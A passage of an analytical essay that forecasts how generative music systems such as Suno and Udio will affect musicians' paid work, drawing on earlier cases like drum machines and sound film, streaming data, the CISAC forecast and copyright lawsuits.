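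The Bureau's record with musicians is another reason for caution. Its table for 2006 implies a projection of about 216,000 jobs in 2016, but by its own estimate there were only 187,600 in 2018. The 2018 to 2028 edition of *Musicians and Singers* projected an increase of 300 jobs. The occupation had 170,400 jobs in 2025, so it would have to add 17,500 in three years to meet that projection. Changes in how the Bureau makes its estimates may account for part of these errors, and no forecaster in 2018 could have allowed for the pandemic. But both projections were too high, even though the Bureau didn't have to account for machines that compose music when it made them.

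## The forecast that the past cases give

By all accounts, players in the affected segments lost paid work to music machines, sometimes most of it, while the number of musicians in the United States kept rising slowly. The table compares five cases in which a machine supplied parts that employers had paid people to play. It omits record sampling, which mostly affected who earned money from old recordings.

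| | Synthesizers | Drum machines | Sampled instruments | Theatre synthesizers | Sound film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task taken over | String and brass accompaniment | Session drumming | Band and orchestra parts in jingles, television and film | Several pit parts at once | All accompaniment of films |
| Loss in the segment | No count | No count | Los Angeles session wages down about 68 percent in 15 years, from all causes | Broadway's guaranteed places down a fifth in 2003 | American theatre musicians down 79 percent in about five years |
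| Whole occupation, United States | Up 5 percent in the 1980s | Up 5 percent in the 1980s | Up 5 percent in the 1980s, about 15 percent in the 1990s | Too few players to show | Up 1 percent in the 1930s |
| New tasks | Playing and programming synthesizers | Drum programming | Recording and programming sample libraries | Operating virtual orchestras | About 200 Hollywood recording jobs, more projection work |
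| Who gained | Keyboard players, composers working alone | A few programmers, later producers | Composers on package deals, library publishers | Keyboard players, producers | Studio players, projectionists, cinema owners |
| Union response | One British branch voted for a ban; the national union wanted staffing rules | Little that reached the studios | Residuals, campaigns against unreported and foreign sessions | Minimums and strikes | A publicity campaign, later recording bans |
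| Quality of evidence | Weak: testimony | Weak: testimony, mostly from famous players | Fair on the loss, poor on the cause | Good on contracts, fair on jobs | Good |

The figure for the 1930s comes from a Census Bureau historical table that counts musicians and music teachers together. There were 130,000 of them in 1920, 165,000 in 1930 and 167,000 in 1940, so growth fell from 27 percent in the 1920s to 1 percent in the 1930s. The slowdown of the 1980s looks similar, with growth falling from 41 percent to 5 percent. For the 1990s, *Artists in the US Workforce* (2009), a blog post that copies figures from the National Endowment for the Arts, reports a rise from about 148,000 musicians to 170,000, although the census changed its occupational categories between the two counts.

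The number of Americans counted as musicians stalled twice but did not fall. The 1930s count doesn't show that performers kept their jobs, though, because it includes teachers and people who were out of work but still gave music as their occupation.

British musicians did much worse than American musicians, because most of their paid work had been in cinemas. In the United States, theatre musicians were only about 13 percent of the musicians counted in the census.

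### Why some segments lost more than others

The share of the job that the machine did explains the size of the losses fairly well. Nationally, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found much the same contrast as in Washington. Musicians lost no jobs to sound in cinemas whose orchestras, of up to 75 players, also gave concerts or played for vaudeville, while ordinary picture houses dismissed all their musicians. Drummers likewise kept some bookings by adding the hi-hat, which drum machines did badly. But the machine only has to satisfy whoever is paying. The eight string players at *Grand Hotel* lost their places even though they could do many things that a synthesizer could not.

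Whether the machine needed a skilled operator affected who got the remaining work but had little effect on how many jobs were lost. Abramson argues in the *New York University Law Review* that electronic instruments displace musicians more than records did because people can make music with them without hiring anyone skilled on a particular instrument. On Broadway the operator still had to be a musician, so a keyboard player gained a better-paid job while several violinists lost theirs.

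Projectionists are the extreme example. The union of stage employees and projectionists grew from 24,342 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president credited the whole increase to sound film. The five large cinema circuits claimed that theatres had added more projectionists than the 10,000 or so musicians they had lost. If they were right, total employment in cinemas hardly changed. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the new projectionists were not displaced musicians, and the musicians' and projectionists' unions had no arrangement for moving people from one job to the other.

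Growth in demand explains little of what happened to musicians' work. Cinema attendance rose by 80 percent while the orchestras disappeared. In 2000 Local 802 said that the recording industry had doubled in less than a decade, but the union's recording work was declining. Allegro blamed that decline on non-union labels and unreported sessions, so some of the missing work was still going to live players on worse terms. New demand did create a few jobs. By 1991 some dance companies were replacing taped music with a synthesizer player, according to the Los Angeles Times. But demand didn't grow enough in any of the music cases to restore the segment's old volume of work, so the cases can't show how much growth that would take.

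Contracts slowed the losses, at least for a while. Washington's cinema musicians kept their jobs until their contract ran out, and Broadway's minimums have lasted in some form for more than sixty years. Local 802 also banned virtual orchestras unless both sides consented in writing, and *The union takes on tech* (Mars, 2024) credits the ban with preventing their widespread use. Mars was an officer of the union, and the minimums had already removed most of the savings from using virtual orchestras, so the ban may deserve less credit. The union had this kind of power only in theatres, because a theatre needs its players in the building every night and other unions could close the show. In the 1930s, when it had no such power over cinemas, Local 802 raised its initiation fee to $100 and admitted no more than 20 new members a month. This created no work but reduced competition for what was left.

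Five cases are too few to test four explanations properly. In the explanation that fits best, the share of the job the machine could do determined the size of the loss, and contracts affected how quickly it happened.

### A forecast from the end of 2022

At the end of 2022, the public had no access to a generative music system that could produce a convincing finished song. A careful forecaster could still have used the effects of the older machines to estimate what such a system would do over ten years. The numbers that follow illustrate the method, and several are guesses.

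The forecaster first chooses a class of past cases, here machines that employers adopted to supply parts they had paid players to perform. This class includes sound film but excludes the Novachord, which hardly anyone bought. For each case, the forecaster then estimates how much of the segment's paid work the machine removed within ten years.

| Case | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesizers, accompaniment | 10 percent | 30 percent | 60 percent |
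| Drum machines, session drumming | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Sampled instruments, film and television | 15 percent | 30 percent | 55 percent |
| Synthesizers, theatre pits | 10 percent | 20 percent | 45 percent |
| Sound film, cinemas | 75 percent | 80 percent | 90 percent |
| Average | 26 percent | 40 percent | 62 percent |

The first two rows are guesses, because nobody counted the bookings. The testimony suggests a real loss, but established players such as Jim Keltner kept working.

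For sampled instruments, the estimate starts from the fall in Los Angeles session wages between 1998 and 2013, which averaged about 7.5 percent a year and compounds to 54 percent over ten years. The three figures come from assuming that samples caused roughly a quarter, half or all of that fall, and that producers moving work abroad caused most of any remainder.

The middle figure for theatres is the 2003 cut in Broadway's minimums. The low figure is based on the assumption that only half the places cut from the minimums became lost jobs, since many shows hired more players than required. The high figure comes from the London production of *Les Misérables*, which went from more than 20 players to 11. The figures for sound film range from slightly below the national loss to 90 percent, the loss in Washington's ordinary cinemas.

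Directly exposed segments, such as stock music and advertising jingles, would therefore lose an average of about 40 percent of their paid work by the end of 2032, with a rough range of 25 to 60 percent for that average. A single segment could do as well as the theatres or as badly as the cinemas, and one in five past cases lost most of its work.

For the whole occupation, the forecaster needs to know how much of it is exposed. In 1992, recording work under American union contracts paid $97 million. The census figures for 1989 imply that American musicians earned about $2.4 billion altogether, including from other jobs, so union recording work was about 4 percent of the total. Non-union sessions and composing might bring the exposed share to 10 percent. The calculation then has three steps:

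1. At the low end, 4 percent of the occupation's work is exposed and 26 percent of that disappears, a loss of 1 percent. At the high end, 10 percent is exposed and 62 percent of it disappears, a loss of about 6 percent.
2. If musicians would otherwise grow in line with a labor force that expands by 5 percent over the decade, their number ends up between 2 percent lower and 4 percent higher.
3. The census gives a check on this. Musicians' share of the labor force fell by about 5 percent in the 1930s and 11 percent in the 1980s. Falls of that size would leave the number of musicians between unchanged and 7 percent lower.

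Together, the past cases give a forecast of between 7 percent fewer musicians and 4 percent more, with a best guess of almost no change. The forecast for the displaced players is much worse, since fewer than a third of the dismissed Washington musicians had any work in music a year later. A forecaster could reasonably expect most of the new work to go to other people.

The next table repeats the calculation with sound film left out and then with sound film counted twice.

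| Reference class | Average loss in the segment | Cases that lost more than half | Change in the whole occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four electronic cases | 30 percent (14 to 55) | 0 of 4 | 7 percent fewer to 4 percent more |
| All five cases | 40 percent (26 to 62) | 1 of 5 | 7 percent fewer to 4 percent more |
| All five, sound film counted twice | 47 percent (34 to 67) | 2 of 6 | 7 percent fewer to 4 percent more |

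Sound film arguably deserves extra weight because a soundtrack, like a system that produces finished songs, delivered a complete performance without needing a musician to operate it. The extra weight moves the middle estimate by only seven points, but it raises the chance of a collapse from zero in the electronic cases to one in three.

The range for the whole occupation is the same in all three versions because only 10 percent of musicians are exposed. If a machine could also do much of what the other 90 percent are paid for, this part of the forecast would be wrong, as it would have been in Britain in 1928.

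### Weaknesses of the sample

Five is a generous count because the electronic cases overlapped. A Los Angeles session player in 1985 faced synthesizers, drum machines and samplers all at once, often in the same studio, and the same census data has to be used to measure the effects of all of them. It may be more honest to treat the four electronic cases as one event with an average loss of 30 percent. Averaging that with the 80 percent loss from sound film gives 55 percent, which is higher than the estimate that counts sound film twice. The choice of how to group the cases therefore changes the forecast more than most of the evidence does.

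The machines also affected every group of musicians, so other artists have to serve as a rough comparison group. In figures from the National Endowment for the Arts, the number of artists other than musicians grew by 48 percent in the 1970s and 61 percent in the 1980s. Musicians' growth was 7 percentage points lower in the first decade and 56 points lower in the second. If machines had caused all of the later gap, they would have left the country with nearly 80,000 fewer musicians, more than half the number it had in 1980. That is hardly believable, because recording was such a small part of the occupation. A boom in design and a change in how the census defined authors also distort the comparison, so it is no use for measuring how much of the slowdown the machines caused.

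People also tend to remember the cases that ended well. Musicians made famous records with synthesizers and drum machines, and those who mastered the instruments still give interviews. We know what became of Washington's cinema musicians only because a government agency looked for them. Past cases collected from musicians' memoirs would overrepresent those whose careers survived.

Some of the bias is in the other direction, toward overstating losses. Unions count lost work most carefully when they are complaining about it, and recoveries attract less attention. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times mentioned that several Hollywood studios had gone back from electronic sounds to traditional instruments, but nobody seems to have counted how many sessions that restored.

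### Automated occupations outside music

Other kinds of work provide a larger sample. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, checked what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations listed in the 1950 American census. He found only one whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation, the elevator operator. People often cite this result as a reason not to worry about machines.

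The result depends heavily on how one classifies the causes. Bessen puts telegraph operators under technological obsolescence, although they too lost their work to new machines. According to Fox News, his count has five occupations in that category and another 32 that disappeared because demand for them fell. Altogether, 38 of the 271 occupations disappeared, or 14 percent. The census also lists cinema musicians only as musicians, an occupation that still exists, so a count like Bessen's would miss their losses. His finding supports the forecast for the whole occupation but has almost no bearing on the forecast for a segment of it.

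Bessen's explanation is more useful than his count. Machines usually automate only part of an occupation, which leaves room for the productivity effect. In the nineteenth century, machines automated 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, but the number of weavers still rose because cloth became so cheap that output grew more than fiftyfold. Cash machines reduced the work of running a bank branch, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers was still rising when Bessen wrote.

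Cinema musicians could not benefit in this way, because an extra showing of a sound film needed no musician, whereas a weaver still did a little work on every yard of cloth. Players can therefore benefit from cheaper music only if each additional piece requires some playing.

Computers also moved work between occupations. Desktop publishing let graphic designers lay out pages themselves, so there were more designers and fewer typesetters, much as keyboard players took over from string sections. Bessen estimates that between 1980 and 2013 an occupation with average computer use grew about 1.7 percent a year faster because of it. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers, and he puts the net gain at only 0.45 percent a year. Computer use was also associated with wider pay gaps within occupations, which he thinks may be because only some workers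 manage to learn the new skills.

Telephone operators are probably the best comparison, because researchers can study how automation affected them in a way they can't for musicians. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, examine how AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in over half of the American network between 1920 and 1940. AT&T converted cities at different times, so the cities still using operators show what would have happened without the machine.

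Automation eliminated most telephone operators' jobs in the converted cities. Yet Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women who reached working age later were no less likely to have a job, because clerical and service work grew. Women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) links patents to individual workers' records and similarly finds that labor-saving technology reduces the earnings of the people exposed to it.

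The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) found that the dial telephone reduced openings for operators by about two-thirds, a loss within the range of the music cases. Adding this as a sixth case raises the average loss in an exposed segment from 40 percent to about 45 percent. Adding weavers and bank tellers as well, who had no loss, lowers it to 33 percent. The middle of the forecast therefore hardly changes, but the range now has to include no loss. That possibility applies mainly where demand can grow enormously and each extra sale still needs some human work.

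Ten years may also be too short a period to judge new tasks. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, note that payroll statistics record job losses promptly but new kinds of work late. They compare American industries by how exposed they were to automation patents in the 1980s. By 1982, firms founded before 1977 had clearly lost ground in the more exposed industries. Newer firms there seem to have made up part of the difference by 1998, but that estimate is smaller than its margin of error. They also cite research finding that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. A forecast for 2032 could be too pessimistic about employment in general and still be right about session players, since someone who loses her bookings at 45 cannot wait a generation for new occupations.

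## Generative music systems and musicians' work

The forecast based on earlier machines starts at the end of 2022, before the generative music systems it was meant to cover were in use. Suno opened its website to the public in December 2023, and its main rival, Udio, followed in April 2024. Both produce a finished recording, whereas a synthesizer or drum machine supplied only one part, and somebody still had to write, sing and mix the song.

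### From a description to a finished song

A user types a sentence such as "slow country song about a broken tractor" and soon receives a song with lyrics, a tune, singing, instruments and a final mix. Shulman (2026) writes in *Introducing v6* that Suno's latest models can also start from a voice memo, a picture or a video. Users can edit the result in plain language, for example by asking for a gospel choir in the chorus, changing one word of the lyrics, or combining the vocals of one song with the drums of another.

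Suno has not published its design, but research models show a common approach. Meta's MusicGen, from 2023, first converts recordings into sequences of numerical codes, 200 for each second of sound, and learns to predict those codes from a written description. To make new music, it predicts a new sequence, 36,000 codes for a three-minute track, and converts it into sound. The codes describe the mixed sound of the whole band, so arranging, playing and mixing happen in one step. A producer who works this way therefore makes no separate decision about whether to book a violinist.

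Producers can still use these systems for a single part, much as they use samplers. Suno's *Spring Sale* lists a tool that splits a song into up to 12 vocal and instrument tracks, and another that adds new vocals or instruments to an existing song. The most expensive plans include Suno Studio, which Contrary Research describes as combining ordinary recording software with AI generation. A songwriter can record her voice and guitar there and have the system add strings. She still writes and sings the song but doesn't have to pay string players.

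When Udio settled a lawsuit with Universal in October 2025, it stopped letting users download their songs and planned to keep the songs inside its own service. An advertising agency can't use a song it can't download, so Udio became much less of a threat to jingle writers.

### What a song costs

Suno charges in credits. According to its *What type of plan do I have?*, fifty credits make ten songs, or about five credits per song. Subscribers could download everything they made until September 2026, when Suno began limiting downloads. The table combines prices from Toolradar's *Suno Pricing 2026* (2026) with the download limits for the two cheaper plans from Blanco's *¿Cuánto cuesta Suno en 2026?* (2026).

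| Plan | Price per month | Songs it can generate | Cost per song generated | Downloads | Cost per song downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | 500 | 2 cents | 20 | 50 cents |
| Premier | $30 | 2,000 | 1.5 cents | 60 | 50 cents |
| Platinum | $120 | 3,000 | 4 cents | 120 | $1 |

The free plan makes ten songs a day but allows no downloads or commercial use.

Suno announced the limits in August, along with watermarking, and TechRadar's *'Great music is made by people'* describes them as an attempt to stop people flooding streaming services. They should reduce the flooding somewhat, because someone who wants to upload 500 songs a month now needs 25 Pro subscriptions, at $250, instead of one. But a composer's client who tries 50 versions of a jingle and keeps the best one still pays $10. The $40 that Tuesday Productions paid a jingle player for an hour in 1982 would now buy 80 downloaded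 songs.

### Whether listeners can tell

In 2025 the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, a French streaming service. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 97 percent of them could not tell AI music from human music in a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. If passing meant labeling all three songs correctly, random guessing would have produced a pass rate of 12.5 percent, compared with the actual 3 percent. People probably did worse than chance because most assumed that songs were human unless something sounded wrong. Three songs are a small sample, and Deezer sells AI-detection software, so it has an interest in showing that people need it.

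In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) played people pairs of songs, one of them made with AI by a Suno customer, and asked them to pick out the AI song. Listeners were somewhat more reliable when the two songs were similar, and they mostly explained their choices by the voice and technical details of the sound.

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports on a second survey, in which 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer found at least one such track in the playlists of nearly 57 percent of the 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026. If the two groups were alike, at least 31 percent of users would be wrong to think their playlists had none.

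Listeners do care about AI when they think about a particular artist. In the same survey, 54 percent said it would be unacceptable for their favorite artist to create a full track with little human involvement. This attitude should protect famous musicians better than anonymous ones, such as composers of background music for kitchen videos. Jimmy Bralower made a similar distinction between drummers whom producers asked for by name and "seat fillers".

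### Uploads, streams and income

Most figures on AI's share of the music market come from Deezer, which runs a detector on the music it receives. In January 2025 it counted about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, a tenth of uploads. By October 2026 it received nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of uploads on the busiest days. But AI tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and Deezer judged that up to 85 percent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

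Uploading a track costs almost nothing, and a track counts as one upload whether it gets a million plays or none. A new track also competes with everything people already know and like. Deezer began deleting AI tracks that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, so it evidently had many such tracks.

Fraud explains why people upload so many AI-generated songs. Streaming services pay out a share of their revenue in proportion to plays, so a fraudster can make money by having automated accounts play his tracks. Using AI to generate thousands of songs lets him spread out the plays, which makes them harder to notice. In 2024 American prosecutors accused Michael Smith of collecting more than $10 million this way with hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

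NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) explains that all the music on a service is paid from the same pool of money, so AI tracks can reduce everyone else's income. In a hypothetical month, a service has €1 million to share among 100 million streams, 2 million of them from AI tracks. If the service counts every stream, the AI tracks earn €20,000. If it excludes 85 percent of the AI streams as fraudulent, 300,000 remain out of 98.3 million, and the AI tracks earn about €3,050. A human musician who would have received €1,000 without the AI tracks then loses about €3. NPR is right that AI music already takes income from musicians, but on Deezer's figures the loss is very small.

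Genuine listening to AI tracks may not have grown much either. In mid-2025 Deezer estimated that AI tracks made up about 0.5 percent of streams and that up to 70 percent of those streams were fraudulent, which left genuine plays at about 0.15 percent of all streams. AI tracks now make up 1 to 3 percent of streams. If 85 percent of those are fraudulent, genuine plays are between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of the total. But Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so its figures partly reflect that policy. A service that recommends them freely could have a much higher share, and the playlists of Deezer's new subscribers suggest that AI tracks reach many listeners elsewhere.

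AI's share of streaming is also a poor measure of lost session work. A session player usually earns a fee for the session and little or nothing from later streams, so she can lose half her bookings while AI's share stays at 1 percent.

### Stock music, advertising and games

Generative systems are likely to replace musicians first in stock music, advertising and low-budget games, where clients want suitable music at a low price and rarely care who made it. These segments also have the least evidence. Few counts exist of library commissions, jingle sessions or game scores since 2023, and the field has no equivalent of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' visits to Washington's cinemas in 1930 and 1931.

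Buyers of AI music have good reasons not to disclose it. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, an essay on American media jobs, the economist Politano (2026) notes that media companies hide their use of AI to avoid a public backlash and to protect their copyrights. American law gives no copyright to music made entirely by a machine, so a company that used an AI jingle could not stop a competitor from copying it. This gives a large advertiser that wants to own its theme tune a reason to keep hiring a composer, but it matters much less to someone who needs 30 seconds of music for a product video.

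Since 2024, Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content. Developers who used AI only for pictures must also disclose it, so the number of disclosures cannot show how many composers lost commissions.

Collecting societies, which gather royalties for songwriters and composers, are in the best position to measure the loss. Broadcasters report which music they use, so a society could check each quarter whether music with no registered human author was replacing library tracks. This would miss most online video, and it would not show how many of the replaced tracks would have involved players, since many library composers were already working alone with sampled instruments.

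A count of AI tracks in use would overstate how much work musicians have lost, because many people who make a song for a birthday video or a school project would never have hired anyone. Sales of sample libraries overstate the loss for the same reason.

### Work and pay since 2023

The number of jobs for American musicians and singers barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but about a third of those jobs are in churches and similar organizations, which have little reason to replace an organist with a finished recording.

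Surveys of musicians mostly measure whether they use AI. The results in ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026) depend heavily on which musicians the researchers asked.

| Survey | People asked | Share who had used AI |
|---|---|---|
| LANDR, a music software company | 1,241 of its users | 87 percent |
| Moises, a music-processing app | 1,525 musicians, mostly recruited through the app | 67 percent |
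| Teosto, Finnish collecting society | 1,108 respondents | 47 percent |
| APRA AMCOS, Australia and New Zealand | 4,274 respondents | 38 percent |
| SGAE, Spanish collecting society | 1,257 creators | 34 percent |

The societies' figures are more accurate for ordinary composers, since people who already pay for music software are likely to try more of it. But "using AI" can mean removing noise from a recording or generating a whole song. A composer who reports using AI may be working faster and earning more, or may be trying to keep up after losing clients.

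Research on freelance work has not yet shown how generative music systems affect musicians' jobs. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that advertised jobs in writing and coding on a large freelance website fell by 21 percent relative to other jobs in the eight months after ChatGPT appeared. They used audio work as one of the comparison fields because they expected language models not to affect it. Their data also end in 2023, before Suno or Udio could have had much effect. The same method would work well for music if somebody compared jobs for jingle writers and singers with jobs for, say, piano tuners.

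According to Politano's newer figures, American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in the four years to September 2026, nearly half of them in film and sound recording. Every digital branch of the arts was losing jobs while in-person entertainment kept growing. He considers this contrast perhaps the clearest evidence of AI's influence, but stresses that it is extremely difficult to prove how large that influence is.

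The contrast resembles the one between Washington's cinemas with and without stage shows, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared musicians with musicians. Politano's film figures include carpenters, camera crews and caterers, and the losses began in 2022, before AI could produce a convincing song. Shrinking television budgets and production moving abroad must account for much of the decline. The decline leaves fewer scores to record, so a Los Angeles violinist may have lost work since 2022 without a machine replacing her.

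### The CISAC forecast

The best-known forecast of musicians' losses from AI came out in December 2024. CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, commissioned it from the consultancy PMP Strategy. According to Wendel's summary, nearly 25 percent of creators' revenues are at risk by 2028, which could amount to €4 billion a year.

The forecast adds together two kinds of loss. Composers and songwriters lose sales when AI music replaces theirs, and they receive nothing when AI companies train on their work. PMP assumed that the rules on AI and copyright would not change. It expected AI music to take about 20 percent of streaming services' revenue by 2028, and about 60 percent of music libraries' revenue.

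The streaming assumption looks much too high given Deezer's figures. Even if AI tracks earned money on all of their streams, their share would have to rise almost sevenfold in about two years, from at most 3 percent to 20 percent. If only genuine streams counted, it would have to rise more than fortyfold. Deezer's restrictions on AI tracks hold the share down, and PMP did not assume that services would adopt such restrictions. Deezer took part in the study and cites it as a reason for its policy, so the forecast may have helped to prevent the predicted outcome.

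The assumption that AI companies would pay nothing has also proved at least partly wrong, since Suno and Udio now pay some record companies. The 60 percent figure for music libraries is the most interesting because substitution is most likely there, and nobody has published the data needed to test it.

Collecting societies may report roughly steady income in 2028 even if the forecast comes true and creators lose €4 billion to AI. If that is a quarter of creators' revenue, the total without AI would be €16 billion. CISAC's societies collected about €12.6 billion for music in 2024, so the forecast seems to assume growth of about 6 percent a year. Losing €4 billion would leave €12 billion, slightly less than in 2024. Collections could also be steady because streaming had stopped growing for some other reason.

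The forecast covers songwriters and composers but not the session fees of the performers who work for them. Performers could do much worse than composers if composers replace them with AI, or somewhat better if clients want a person on stage.

### Lawsuits and licenses

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Suno acknowledged that its training data included practically every music file of reasonable quality on the open internet. The company relies on fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh several factors, including harm to the market for the original, so a judge may have to decide whether generated music substitutes for existing recordings, and economists still lack evidence on this.

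Warner settled with Suno in November 2025. Suno agreed to launch licensed models and retire its old ones (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). It released the new models in September 2026 with Warner, BMG and Believe, a distributor for independent artists, as partners. Constantin points out that Suno does not disclose which recordings it trained them on.

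Universal and Sony did not settle with Suno, and nine days after the new models appeared, they filed a second suit over 60,202 more recordings. They argue that Suno found an indirect way to train these models on unlicensed music too (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). In its reply, Suno again admitted taking training audio from YouTube (PayAuthors, 2026, *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings*).

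American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that somebody knowingly copies. Suno could owe at most $84 million in the first suit, which covers 560 recordings, and $9 billion in the second. Courts rarely award the maximum, but the size of the sum still gives Suno a strong reason to settle. On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until the judge has ruled on fair use in the first (PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026)).

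Other recent rulings have gone against AI companies. In September 2026 a US federal appeals court rejected a fair use defense in a case about an AI legal search tool (*US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, Music Business Worldwide, 2026). The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle Suno's case. In Europe, *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reports that Suno lost to GEMA, the German collecting society, which had accused it of producing songs very similar to hits such as "Daddy Cool".

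A court victory for the record companies would probably not bring back much session work. After the sampling cases of the 1990s, record companies sold licenses and producers kept sampling. The settlements with Suno and Udio have followed the same pattern of licensing, and a licensed system can replace a session singer as well as an unlicensed system can.

### Who gets the money

Under Suno's new agreements, the record companies receive a share of its revenue from the day the models launched. The companies decide how much to pass on to artists, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026). Artists can also opt in to future products based on their own music and be paid for them, but Suno has yet to release any.

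Session players are last in line to be paid, as Clyde Stubblefield was when other people sampled his drumming. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, claiming that the companies had licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without telling or paying the musicians who played on them. The case depends on Article 21(a) of the union's recording contract, which covers new uses of old recordings. According to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026), the union argues that training an AI model is a new use, so the companies had to notify the union and negotiate payment. The companies reply that the contract sets no rate for AI, so the matter belongs in contract talks.

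The companies have a point about the missing rate, but an obligation to negotiate would mean little if a company could sell the license first and negotiate afterward. Their position is also awkward because in 2024 they told the courts that Suno and Udio were harming human creators. They have asked the judge to dismiss the case. If he refuses, they may have to reveal the terms of their AI deals and which recordings they handed over.

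By a rough calculation, session players could hope for only modest payments from Suno. At $8 a month, the lowest rate for annual subscribers, its two million subscribers would bring in $192 million a year. If a tenth of that were divided among as many people as worked on union record sessions in 1992, each would get about $1,500 a year. That would be welcome, but it would not replace a living from studio work, and any union is unlikely to win close to a tenth of Suno's revenue.

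Other contracts cover new recordings. The record companies' 2024 agreement with SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and recording singers, defines a singer as a human being and requires consent and payment before a company releases a recording with a digital copy of someone's voice. The musicians' federation won its first AI protections in film and television in its 2024 contracts with the Hollywood studios. These terms help people whom a company has hired or wants to imitate. They do much less for a singer who isn't hired because the producer generated an anonymous voice, and they don't cover a composer who delivers a finished score outside the union contract.

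### The earlier forecast after four years

The ten-year forecast based on the past cases runs to 2032. Four of those years have passed, and Suno has been available for about three of them.

| What earlier machines suggested | Evidence by late 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The number of American musicians changes little, between 7 percent fewer and 4 percent more by 2032 | Jobs up 0.4 percent from 2024 to 2025 | Holds, but the test is weak |
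| Directly exposed segments lose about 40 percent of their paid work by 2032 | No yearly counts for stock music or jingles | Unknown |
| Growth in demand does not restore players' work | Far more recordings, and the new ones need no players | Holds |
| Much of the gain goes to people other than the displaced players | AI companies and record companies were paid first | Holds |
| Some musicians gain as skilled operators of the machine | Users edit songs in plain language | Looks doubtful |
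| Union contracts slow the losses | Contracts cover consent and payment more than hiring | Unknown |

The second row matters most to session players. A loss of 40 percent over ten years is about 5 percent a year, so if the decline began when Suno opened, the exposed segments would have lost about 14 percent of their work by now. Record releases fell by almost that much every two years in the early 1980s, so an ordinary slump could cause a loss of this size or make one caused by AI hard to detect.

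A collapse like the one in cinemas would be easier to see, and the available evidence shows no sign of one in recorded music as a whole. A collapse in stock music is still possible, because library composers who stop getting commissions barely show up in the statistics.

The productivity effect has been as weak for players as the past cases suggested it would be. Deezer now receives about nine times as many AI tracks a day as it did in January 2025, but making more of them requires no playing.

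The forecast was least accurate about operators. Drum programming gave specialists work for a few years, but generative systems may do so only briefly, if at all. Suno designs its models for people with no training, and a producer who wants a different chorus can just ask for one. Experienced producers probably get better results, and some will earn money from that skill.

Samplers and synthesizers favored composers who worked alone, such as Jan Hammer, who scored *Miami Vice*. A generative system also writes the music, so the producers of a similar show could now try to do without a composer. No machine in the reference class competed with composers in this way, so the forecast gives little guidance on how many composers will lose work.

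## How AI's wider range of tasks changes the forecast

The forecast based on earlier music machines depends on AI affecting recording work roughly as they did. Many people doubt that it will, because AI can perform a much wider range of tasks, both within one occupation and across occupations. A drum machine supplied one part and left people to compose, arrange, sing and produce, while a generative music system can do all of these. A drummer who lost studio work in 1985 could program, compose for television or leave music, but a drummer who loses work to AI may find that it is affecting those other jobs at the same time.

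AI can do a wider range of musical tasks than synthesizers, drum machines and samplers, which should increase the loss of paid work in the exposed segments. Its ability to do tasks in other occupations should matter more for what happens to people after they lose that work.

### One commercial in 1985 and 2026

The table lists the tasks in making music for a 30-second commercial at a recording session in 1985 and for a commission in 2026. The tasks are much the same, except that advertisers now also need shorter versions for social media.

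| Task | Drum machine, 1985 | Synthesizers and samplers, 1985 | Generative music system, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the client what the music is for | No | No | No |
| Write the words | No | No | Yes |
| Write the tune | No | No | Yes |
| Arrange the parts | No | No | Yes |
| Play the drums | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Play the other instruments | No | Partly, with a keyboard player | Yes |
| Sing | No | No | Yes |
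| Record and mix | No | No | Yes |
| Fit the music to the film | No | No | Partly |
| Make shorter versions | Not needed | Not needed | Partly |
| Choose the final version and answer for it | No | No | No |

The drum machine could do one of the ten tasks in 1985, while a generative system can do seven of the eleven in 2026 and part of two more.

Suppose the 1985 session employed 16 people: a composer, an arranger, a drummer, eight other players, three singers, an engineer and a producer. If the producer programmed the drums, 15 people still had work. If one keyboard player also replaced the eight other players, only eight people still had work. A producer with a generative system can make the whole track alone. The hip-hop producer Timbaland has begun working with Suno, and Anthem Press' *Artificial Intelligence and Music* (2026) says he can make thousands of tracks on his laptop without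 other studio labor.

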